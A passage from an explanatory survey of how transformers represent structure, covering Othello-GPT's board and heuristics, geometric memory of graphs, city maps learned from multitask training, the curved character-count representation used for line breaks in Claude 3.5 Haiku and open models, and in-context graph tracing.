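Lin and colleagues suspect that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. Besides the local rules, they found neurons that respond mainly to the move number. These may help because corner squares, for example, are never legal in the first few moves but are more likely to be legal later. A collection of imperfect rules would also explain why the model occasionally makes mistakes that a simple Othello program would not. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58.

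This evidence concerns how the model computes the board. It doesn't rule out that the model represents the board, or that the rules are related to one another. A reader of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that any algorithm looks like many local checks when all its steps run in parallel. If the rules for different squares are shifted copies of one another, a short description could generate them all, and the "bag" of rules would be a parallel version of a compact algorithm.

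In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) treat squares and colours as separate concepts and report structure that the usual probes, fitted separately for each square, do not capture. This suggests that the model does not represent the board as 64 unrelated variables, but it shows little about the rules the model uses to compute the board.

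### Tests on whole games

Another objection is that a high rate of legal moves can be misleading, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a model that always picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues define a recovered world model as one that accepts every legal continuation and no illegal ones after every legal sequence.

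The tests compare pairs of opening move sequences. If two openings lead to the same board, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other, as the rules require. The championship version of Othello-GPT did poorly on both tests, and for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it did not accept the same continuations. It also failed when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The random-game version did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after such replacements.

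These results support the claim that the version trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues and Singh and colleagues studied, represents a coherent board. They undermine that claim for the version trained on championship games, where nonlinear probes were also less accurate, with a lowest error of 9.4 percent. The comparison does not show why the championship version failed, because its training games were both far fewer and more strategic.

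Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger claim in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, that a model with a world model should apply it to new tasks. They assigned each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned their own models on a few examples and checked how the models labelled the rest. Move lists that lead to the same board should get the same label, and those that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The paper scores the models on each of these expectations, with a maximum of 1.

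| Transformer before fine-tuning | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello therefore did not make the transformer more likely to treat the board as the relevant variable. In further tests, the models tended to group together different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba models, which do not use attention, to predict the board itself, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the correct ones.

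This is evidence against the model having a board representation that it readily reuses, but not against it having one that it uses to predict moves. In Othello-GPT, the later layers turn the board into legal moves, so fine-tuning might pick up what is most prominent near the output. The models may also have been weaker than Li and colleagues'. The paper reports in one passage that about 90 percent of top predictions were legal, and in another that nearly 100 percent were.

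Researchers could help separate these explanations by running the 2025 test on the original random-game model, with the new task attached to the layer where the board is clearest. If the model still ignored the board, that would be better evidence that it uses the board only to predict moves. For the championship version, they could probe the model after two openings that lead to the same board but different predictions. If the decoded boards differ, the model has computed at least one of them wrongly, and if they match, later layers must be using something besides the board.

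The dispute over local rules needs a different test. Lin and colleagues propose rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from the rules researchers find. There would be good reason to call those rules one algorithm if a short description could generate them for every square and the rebuilt model made the same mistakes as the original. If each square needed its own exceptions, "bag of heuristics" would be more accurate.

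## Entities arranged as a map

An Othello board changes with every move, so the model has to work out its state again for each sequence of moves. Other structures, such as which places roads connect, stay the same throughout training. A model can store these connections in its weights, and how it stores them affects which questions it can answer.

Suppose four villages on the island, numbered 1 to 4, lie in that order along one road. The training data contain only pairs of neighbours (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4), in both directions, so villages 1 and 4 never appear together. Given one village, the model has to predict a neighbour.

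### Two ways to store a link

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compare two ways to memorise such links. One is the associative memory that Bietti and colleagues used to explain induction heads. Here it links the villages' arbitrary, nearly perpendicular vectors $\Phi$:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W\approx\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\Phi(u)\Phi(v)^\top.$$

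Here $f(u)[v]$ is the logit for $v$ when the input is $u$, and $E$ is the set of links. If the vectors have length 1, the logit is about 1 for linked villages and about 0 for all other pairs.

The alternative, which they call geometric memory, needs no matrix in the middle. The vectors themselves reflect the links:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v).$$

In the simplest case, each village's vector is a single number. The numbers 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92 work for this road, as the scores from village 1 show:

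| Storage | Village 2 | Village 3 | Village 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lookup table | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.85 |

Both rank the real neighbour first, but only the map's scores show that village 3 is nearer than village 4. From village 2, the map's scores are 0.35 for village 1, −0.15 for village 3 and −0.35 for village 4, so both neighbours again rank above village 4. The map's one flaw is that village 1's score for itself, 0.85, is higher than its score for its neighbour.

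The four numbers come from the graph Laplacian, $L=D-A$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each link, and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each village's number of links. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales. For the first village, for example, $L$ gives 0.92 − 0.38 = 0.54, which is 0.59 times 0.92, and the same factor applies to the other three. For any list of numbers $x$,

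$$x^\top Lx=\sum_{\text{links }(u,v)}(x_u-x_v)^2,$$

so eigenvectors with small factors change slowly along the road. The slowest gives every village the same number and contains no information. The next slowest is the one above, and it puts the villages in order. The fastest is (0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38), which changes sign at every step.

### Finding a path

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used path-star graphs to test what a model can do with stored links. In these graphs, thousands of arms of equal length lead out from a central hub. The model receives the node at the end of an arm, called a leaf, and must output the path from the hub to that leaf. Training included every link in the graph as a separate pair, but complete paths for only 75 percent of the arms. The test used leaves from the other arms.

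The difficult step is choosing the first node after the hub. Suppose one arm runs from the hub through a, b and c to the leaf d. With a lookup table, the model has to go from d to c, from c to b and from b to a before it outputs anything. Training scores only the result, so a model that gets two of the three steps right does no better than one that gets none. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm, so finding the right one should take an impractical amount of training.

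Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed what usually makes such problems easier. All the arms were equally long, so the model could not start with short ones. The arms shared no nodes except the hub, so it could not reuse pieces of other paths. In the strictest version, they scored the model during training only on the first node after the hub.

The models still predicted the first node for unseen leaves with up to 100 percent accuracy on graphs with up to about 50,000 nodes. Random guessing among 10,000 arms would be right 0.01 percent of the time. Mamba models also succeeded, so the task does not require attention. When the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights, transformers fail this task even on tiny graphs.

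With a map, the difficult step needs only one comparison. If all the nodes on an arm have similar embeddings, the model can select whichever neighbour of the hub is most similar to the leaf. The trained embeddings fit this explanation, since a leaf's embedding was closer to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms, even for arms whose paths were not in the training data.

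The evidence that the models use this arrangement is indirect. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, a transformer failed the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. This shows that the model needs trainable embeddings, but not that it relies on this arrangement. The researchers also have no proof that composing lookups is too hard here. Existing theorems mostly show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, without identifying which one.

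The result also depended on how the models were trained:

- **Reversed links.** On the large graphs, the model had to train on each link in both directions. With only outward links, it struggled to produce paths in either direction. With only inward links, it could trace some paths from the leaf back to the hub but not the other way. Language models have a similar weakness called the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" often cannot get from B to A.
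- **Pause tokens.** The researchers added five to ten dummy tokens after the leaf, which give the model extra computation before it answers. More pause tokens made it learn faster.
- **Mixed training.** Links and paths alternated during training. When the model learned all the links first and then trained on paths, its accuracy reached a high peak but usually collapsed soon afterwards.

The task is also simpler than most route-finding, because the graph branches only at the hub. In a version where every node branched, the transformer did better than chance, but it did much worse when the test paths were in entirely different branches from the training paths than when the test and training paths shared some nodes.

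### Why the map is hard to explain

The embeddings formed a similar arrangement when the model trained only on single links, so the path-finding examples do not seem necessary for the map, even though a map helps with them. When the researchers then fine-tuned such a model on the first node, it could learn to find paths to unseen leaves, though only briefly.

The models formed maps even though a lookup table would have fit. The researchers trained small networks on four small graphs, including a 4-by-4 grid and a ring of 15 nodes. When they froze the embeddings at random values and trained only one matrix, the networks memorised every link. The same networks formed maps when the embeddings were trainable. Maps formed even in a network 512 numbers wide, trained without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

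A lookup table is also quicker to learn than a map. In a wide network, the table took two training steps and the map took 100 to 200.

The remaining candidate explanation is that a map describes the data more compactly. For the ring, a lookup table has to store one of 15 nodes for each of 15 links, which takes about 59 bits. A map needs two coordinates per node, each with about 7.5 distinguishable values, which takes about 87 bits. Storing every link in both directions doubles the table to 117 bits, making it larger than the map. But in small graphs, maps formed even when the researchers trained the model on links in only one direction.

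These experiments rule out only the straightforward version of each explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the map might still be simpler by a subtler measure. Their results also show that the preference for maps depends on training settings and is not a fixed property of the architecture. On the ring, with a low learning rate and no regularisation, a network whose embeddings started with small random values formed a weak map, while one whose values started 50 times larger formed a lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding strong weight decay brought the map back.

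### What a simpler model explains

Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied how a map forms by removing everything between the embeddings and the output. The resulting model resembles Node2Vec, an older method for turning graph nodes into vectors. The model scores two nodes by the dot product of their embeddings, so it has no middle matrix in which to store a lookup table.

If the rows of $V$ are the node embeddings, training changes them according to

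$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\eta\,C(t)\,V(t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the data. During training, the fast-changing eigenvectors of the Laplacian faded from $V$. Meanwhile, $C$ changed until multiplying it by the slow ones gave approximately zero. The product $CV$ then vanished and learning stopped, leaving only the slow eigenvectors in the embeddings. On the ring and the grid, the model used only two dimensions, although it had 100 available.

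This tendency to keep the slow eigenvectors, called spectral bias, explains how training on single links can produce a map of the whole graph. The slow eigenvectors describe large-scale layout, such as which end of the road a village is near. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself several times counts routes of several links, and roughly the same eigenvectors dominate the result. Earlier theories obtained the same bias by limiting the number of dimensions, adding regularisation or training on longer routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used none of these, but their support for this account is limited to experiments on small graphs and a partial proof.

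The simpler model cannot use the usual kind of lookup table, so it cannot show why a transformer learns a map instead. The transformers' maps were also less orderly than the simpler model's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that a transformer combines a map with some associative memory, but they have not measured how much it uses each.

Some of the apparent disorder is useful. In networks with a middle layer, the embeddings' values along certain directions change sign between neighbouring nodes, like the fastest eigenvector in the village example. A middle layer can subtract that eigenvector's products from the scores. Subtracting them in full gives every pair of neighbours a score of 0.71 and every other pair of different villages a score of −0.71. Village 1's score for itself drops from 0.85 to 0.71, equal to its neighbour's, and subtracting slightly more makes the neighbour's score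 higher.

After this correction, villages 3 and 4 have the same score from village 1. The embeddings still contain the order of the villages, but the scores now look like those of a lookup table, so a researcher who examined only the model's outputs would miss the map.

### Facts stored in the embeddings

Embeddings can store facts even when there is no overall layout to discover. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel and colleagues gave 4,096 subjects up to 16 relations each, such as birthplace or occupation, and assigned the attributes at random. A one-layer transformer memorised everything at a width of 128 when its embeddings were trainable, but with 16 relations it needed a width of at least 512 when they were frozen at random values.

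Each trained embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for the subject's attributes, and the feed-forward layer selected the attribute needed to answer the question. Unlike the path-star embeddings, these do not encode distances, but Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly whether the model uses them. When they changed the part of an activation that encoded one attribute, the model's answer for that relation changed accordingly, while its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same.

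They then froze the rest of the model, replaced every fact with a new random one, and calculated embeddings to encode them. Without further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. The feed-forward layer had therefore learned a general way to select an attribute, not the facts themselves.

The model's errors also indicate how it stores facts. When the embeddings were too narrow for all the facts, 78 to 84 percent of the wrong answers were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation. The rate expected by chance is 0.37 percent. In one comparison at similar overall accuracy, the rate was 84 percent with trained embeddings and 39 percent with frozen ones.

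Some multi-step questions remain hard even with structured embeddings. "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" combines two relations. With $R$ relations and $k$ steps, there are $R^k$ such questions about each subject, so 16 relations and three steps give 4,096. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model that answers in one pass needs either embeddings large enough to hold all these answers or other weights that store part of the fact table. The path-star task does not require this because it has only one question per leaf, and the embedding only needs to identify the leaf's arm. A model that writes out the intermediate steps does not require it either, because it can look up each new entity's embedding in turn.

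### A world of cities

Positions on a real map determine many facts at once, unlike roads and random facts, which have to be memorised one by one. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used 5,075 real cities, each with a random identifier such as "c_1234". A table of the distances between all pairs would have about 12.9 million entries, but those distances can be computed from two coordinates per city, or 10,150 numbers. The six-layer transformers received only questions about the cities and their answers, never the coordinates.

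Park wrote seven tasks. In five, the model had to give the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle or area formed by three, or the perimeter formed by several. In the other two, it had to determine whether a city lies inside the outline of a group or whether two lines between cities cross.

Models trained on one task at a time arranged the same cities quite differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, the compass direction task separate clusters, and the inside-or-outside task a diffuse cloud. Linear probes could recover the coordinates well for every task except line crossing, which no model learned when trained on it alone. Probes can therefore recover location from two models even when their representations have very different geometries.

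To compare whole arrangements, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ contain two models' activations for the same cities, with one row per city. After centring, the matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ contain the dot product for every pair of cities in each model. CKA measures how well the two sets of dot products match:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}.$$

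The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in $K$ and $L$, and the denominator adjusts for their overall size. CKA is 1 if the arrangements differ only by rotation, reflection or uniform scaling. For example, the village positions (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92) have a CKA of 0.995 with evenly spaced positions (3, 1, −1, −3) and 0 with the sign-flipping eigenvector.

For models trained on single tasks, CKA was as low as 0.48, even excluding line crossing. When Park trained each model on two tasks, CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations. For models with no tasks in common, it averaged about 0.85 in the later layers, and training on three tasks hardly raised this average. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities so clearly that PCA alone showed a recognisable world map.

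Park considers this partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that models trained on more tasks should become more alike because fewer representations work for all of them. All the models were trained on the same total number of examples, so longer training does not explain the result. However, each added task brought another million distinct examples, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of more varied tasks from that of more varied data.

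Models could learn line crossing once Park combined it with any one of the other tasks. Park suggests that the other task leads the model to develop coordinates, which it can then use to work out whether lines cross. Models learned the inside-or-outside task on its own, and its answers are also yes or no, so the yes-or-no format cannot fully explain why line crossing was difficult to learn alone.

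### Adding new cities

If all seven tasks use one shared map, a model that learns a new city's position through one task should be able to use that position in the others. Park tested this by adding Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and fine-tuning the seven-task model on 100,000 questions involving them. The fine-tuning data also included some original examples to keep the model from forgetting the other cities.

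Learning Atlantis through the angle task improved the model's answers about the new cities in all the tasks, while learning it through the distance task improved only its distance answers. Missing information does not explain this difference, because a city's distances to three others not in a line determine its position, and each new city appeared in about 1,000 questions or more.

Park then fine-tuned the model on every pair of tasks, expecting training on both to work at least as well as training on the better one alone. Pairs that included distance often gave worse results, so adding distance questions undid some of the benefit of the other task. Park calls tasks like distance "divergent", meaning that models trained on them alone have unusually low CKA with models trained on other tasks. But distance is the only divergent task in the experiment, so it is unclear whether low CKA would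 predict the same harm with other tasks. Park describes the findings as correlational.

Park also fitted a probe to the positions of ordinary cities and applied it to the cities of Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning included distance than when it did not. When Atlantis was in the training data from the start, the model placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean was not the problem. A model with about four times as many parameters showed the same pattern, so limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation.

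Park hypothesizes that fine-tuning on distance stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use. High CKA is compatible with this, because directions in which the activations vary little hardly affect CKA. The distance task may have used such directions for the original cities too. Alternatively, all the tasks may use the shared map for the original cities, and fine-tuning on distance may have stored the new ones differently.

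Activation patching on the original cities could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would replace only the part of one city's activation that lies along the map's directions with the corresponding part from another city. If the answers to all seven tasks changed to match the second city, that would mean the tasks share the map and the problem lies in how fine-tuning adds cities to it. If the distance answers did not change fully, that would mean the distance task used something else even before fine-tuning.

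## Counting along a curve

The position within a line of text changes with every token, unlike the locations of the cities on Park's map, so a model has to compute it as it processes the text. Lines in old emails, source code and court rulings often break at a fixed maximum width, and to predict such text, a model has to detect when the line is full.

Suppose lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, which would make 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46 characters. The model has to infer the limit from earlier lines, and tokens vary in length without indicating it. The character count is therefore a latent variable. Researchers first found its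 representation in a large model, and a toy transformer came later.

### The curve in a large model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026, first published October 2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the correct character count at every token. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

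When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. A linear probe on an early layer still decoded the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A linear probe can work on such a curve, just as height tells you how far you have climbed a spiral staircase.

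Removing these six dimensions greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break, so the model uses the count stored there.

### Why a curve separates counts better than a line

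A straight line has too little room for 150 counts. If no vector can be longer than 1, a line through the centre runs from −1 to 1, and evenly spaced counts are about 0.013 apart. If normalisation gives every vector length 1, a line that misses the centre becomes an arc of at most half a circle, and the average spacing is at most about 0.021.

A curve in more dimensions can wind. For example, one pair of coordinates can make half a turn while another pair makes three full turns:

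$$v(n)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta_n,\ \sin\theta_n,\ \cos6\theta_n,\ \sin6\theta_n),\qquad \theta_n=\frac{\pi(n-1)}{149}.$$

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbouring counts are now 0.091 apart, nearly seven times as far as they were on the line. Counts 50 apart almost coincide on the fast pair, but the slow pair keeps them 0.71 apart. Several circles together separate numbers in modular addition in much the same way.

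The disadvantage is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. In this example, the cosine between two counts is −0.07 when they are 25 apart and 0.75 when they are 50 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound in Haiku and call it ringing. Ringing also appeared when they simulated 100 points in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest. Haiku's curve also doesn't separate neighbouring counts perfectly, since probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

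### Comparing two curves by rotation

A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width, which Haiku represents on a second curve at the line-break token of each finished line. An attention head compares two quantities by taking a dot product. If both quantities lay on straight lines, this would amount to multiplying them. At a count of 42, a width of 100 would then score twice as high as a width of 50, even though the end of the line is much further away.

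On a circle, the head can rotate one of the points first. If count $i$ is at angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ is at $\omega k$, moving the count forward by eight characters gives the score

$$\cos\omega(k-i-8).$$

Within one turn of the circle, this is highest when eight characters remain, whatever the width.

Haiku's heads do the same with more complicated curves. In the residual stream, the probe directions for a count and a width were most alike when the two numbers were equal, with a cosine of only about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices transformed them, each count's direction almost exactly matched that of a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

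One head is not enough, because its output with 5 characters remaining is similar to its output with 17. The model uses sets of about three heads that rotate the curves by different amounts, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances near the end of the line. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single plane can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this plane identified where line breaks belong with an AUC of 0.91, and some of the errors came from the model's prediction of the next word.

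The count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. Each of the main heads in the first layer makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects it if those tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs lies on a curve. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reached 0.97.

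If this account is right, drawing the heads' attention away from the last line break should upset the count. The researchers had noticed that some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a break only moderately, and the pairs that drew more attention away from the last line break tended to lower it more.

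T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar smooth, ordered curves in open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, mostly in three dimensions rather than six. Size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks. Pythia-410m got 63.8 percent right, while the larger GPT-2-XL got 19.7 percent, and T-Tech suggests that differences in training data are responsible. In the three strongest models whose curves T-Tech measured, one turn of the curve covered about 155 characters. The test text had lines of up to 150 characters, so the length of a turn may reflect the range of counts in the test rather than a fixed property of the models.

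### How the curve forms in a small transformer

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width and tracked the curve during training. During a phase change, the model began to predict line breaks accurately as an ordered curve for the count emerged.

Early in training, removing the subspace for the count had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same ablation raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a line break. An ablation can only remove an ability the model already has. Before the curve forms, a model can still learn how common line breaks are without counting. If a line has a dozen tokens, for example, it can give a break a probability of one in thirteen at every position. The growing effect indicates that the predictions came to depend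 on the subspace while the curve was forming in it.

This is better evidence of use than the timing of the phase change alone. However, the ablation removes the count together with its shape, so it doesn't show that the count had to lie on a curve. The task is also easier than Haiku's because the width is fixed. The model only has to recognise when the count is close to one particular number, so it doesn't need to rotate one curve against another.

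Chaudhari also found signs that training was escaping from a saddle, a point where the loss is nearly flat but slopes downwards in some direction. Such a direction appeared temporarily during the phase change, and the attention weights changed along only a few directions. Smaller starting weights delayed the change. In the simplest model of a saddle, a weight that starts at size $\alpha$ grows as $\alpha e^{ct}$, so it reaches a given size $W$ after a time of

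$$\frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{W}{\alpha}.$$

Each tenfold reduction in the starting size then adds the same delay.

A straight line is sometimes enough to represent an ordered quantity. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to compare 10, 15 or 20 ranked items and arranged them along a line. A line from −1 to 1 has enough room for this few values. Even 20 of them would be 0.105 apart, slightly more than the gap between neighbouring counts when 150 are placed on the winding curve above. The task also only required deciding which item ranked higher, which can be done without a score that peaks at a particular difference.

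With 15 items, the model learned to answer its training comparisons correctly almost immediately. Later, its accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons and the straightness of the line rose together, then both declined as training continued. A researcher who examined only the final model would have underestimated how orderly the representation had been earlier in training.

### Training a model towards a chosen helix

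Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve the curve instead of removing it. They used the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which they kept frozen apart from a small set of additional weights in its first six layers. They trained these weights to move the average activation for each count $v$ towards a point on a helix:

$$u_v=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \frac{v}{155}\right).$$

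Linear probes read the three coordinates from the activations. A second loss term controlled how widely the activations for the same count were scattered. The loss did not depend on the model's output.

For comparison, they trained the same additional weights in other ways. Task training used the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Direct regression trained the activations so that a linear probe would output the count itself. They trained all versions on lines of up to 150 characters and tested them on lines of up to 300. The error is the average number of characters by which the first predicted break misses the limit, allowing for the length of the next word.

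| Training | Average error (characters) |
|---|---:|
| None | 13.5 |
| Task training | 4.6 |
| Helix | 7.3 |
| Direct regression of the count | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| Helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Helix in the top three PCA directions | 13.2 |

Training on the helix achieved about 70 percent of the improvement from task training. Direct regression achieved 90 percent of the helix's improvement, so most of the gain seems to come from a more accurate count, whatever its shape. However, this comparison does not test a line against a curve, because direct regression controls only one direction and can leave the model's existing curve in place in the others. Training on the helix in random directions achieved nearly half the improvement, perhaps because the additional weights still had to compute the count to place it there.

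Ablations in the original model give limited support to the helix. Removing the three directions of the helix probes had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, the range used to fit the helix, and raised the error mainly on longer lines. Removing the top three PCA directions raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, so within that range the model depends much more on the PCA directions than on the probe directions. The helix describes the activations poorly on longer lines, where removing the probe directions matters most. It explains 69 percent of their variation in the three probe directions for counts up to 150, but only 18 percent for counts up to 300, because the activations do not make a second turn.

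Patching leads to a similar conclusion. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying the whole activation at the same layer reduced it to 7.3. So most of the improvement reached the later layers through directions the loss did not target.

Other changes could account for some of the gain. The original model's average error is high partly because it sometimes breaks a line 40 to 100 characters too early. Helix training made early breaks more common but kept them closer to the limit, so it may have prevented the worst mistakes without making the count much more precise. Helix training also seems to have affected more than the count, since it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 percent, while task training lowered it only to 64.9.

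The shape made a bigger difference in the second task, with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama answered 36.3 percent correctly. When the researchers trained its representations of the starting month and the number of months to add towards circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, accuracy rose to 73.3 percent. Placing the same values along evenly spaced lines gave 60.5 percent, and putting them at shuffled positions on the circles gave 10.2 percent. These comparisons are better evidence that a particular arrangement helps, because the variables were the same each time. Task training reached 71.9 percent at best. When the researchers chose settings on a separate set of questions, task training and training towards circles each averaged 62.8 percent.

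The improvement again did not come directly from the circles. Copying the circle coordinates into the original model raised its accuracy to only 37.3 percent, while copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 68.9 percent. Those directions mainly encoded the sum of the two numbers. The loss never targeted the sum, so tidier representations of the two inputs seem to have helped the model compute a more accurate sum elsewhere in its activations.

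## Structure learned from the prompt

Models can store maps of roads and cities in their weights, but a prompt can also introduce a layout that is new to the model. To study this, researchers give a synthetic task to a pretrained language model, so they know the rule that generated the prompt but don't control what the model learned beforehand.

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) introduced a task called in-context graph tracing. They place common, unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a 4-by-4 grid. The prompt is a random walk on the grid, written as a list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before it. The model has to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word, without being told about the grid.

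### Words that move into place

Park and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B. For each word, they averaged the activations from its recent occurrences and applied PCA to the averages. As the prompt grew longer, the averages in the late layers formed a recognisable grid. The same happened with a ring and a hexagonal lattice, and in smaller Llama and Gemma models. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

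Words sometimes kept their ordinary meanings in the model's representations. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the first two principal components still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new order.

To measure how well the activations fit a graph, Park and colleagues used its Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between linked words:

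$$E=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}\|h_i-h_j\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. Their own formula counts each link twice, which doubles every value but doesn't affect comparisons. Low energy means that neighbours on the graph are close together in the activations.

Suppose a ring runs apple, sand, milk, rock and back to apple. If the words lie in that order at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each link has a squared length of 2, and the energy is 8. If "sand" and "milk" swap places, two of the links become diagonals with a squared length of 4, and the energy rises to 12.

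Energy also falls if all the activations shrink, even when their arrangement stays the same. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, therefore divide energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words. They also use distance correlation, which compares the distance between two words' activations with the number of steps between them on the graph, including for pairs that are not neighbours.

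| Arrangement of the ring | Energy | Share of all squared distances | Distance correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct order | 8 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Correct order, half the size | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| "Sand" and "milk" swapped | 12 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

For this ring, 0.50 is the lowest possible share. Four words at equal distances from one another would have a share of 0.67.

Park and colleagues prove that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing, their leading principal components are the slow eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, like the one that put the island's villages in order. In Llama, the first two components had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with these eigenvectors for the grid and the ring, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

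The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded, again from timing, that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

### Tasks that require the new structure

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use such a layout for anything else. They gave lines and grids of 16 or 25 words to OLMo-2-13B and three Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The activations generally came to match the layouts by both measures.

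The first task was still to predict the next word, but the researchers varied where they put the walk. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens. The models reliably gave a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second.

In the second task, called adaptive world modeling, the prompt contains a walk followed by examples of a rule that links positions on the layout. If the rule is "two rows down", each example pairs a word with the word two rows below it. The model must then apply the rule to a new word. All four models did poorly. Some of their better results were on the 4-by-4 grid, where accuracy was about 40 percent for both "one row down" and "two rows down".

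Guessing can do nearly as well. For "one row down", picking a neighbour of the word at random is right 33 percent of the time. For "two rows down", the grid has only eight pairs, and each of the 16 words is in exactly one of them. The prompt gave six of these pairs as examples, which left the word in the question and three others, one of which was the answer. Picking one of those three at random would also be right 33 percent of the time.

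Models were usually much more accurate when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some then got over 75 percent right on the 4-by-4 grid, so the rules were not the main obstacle.

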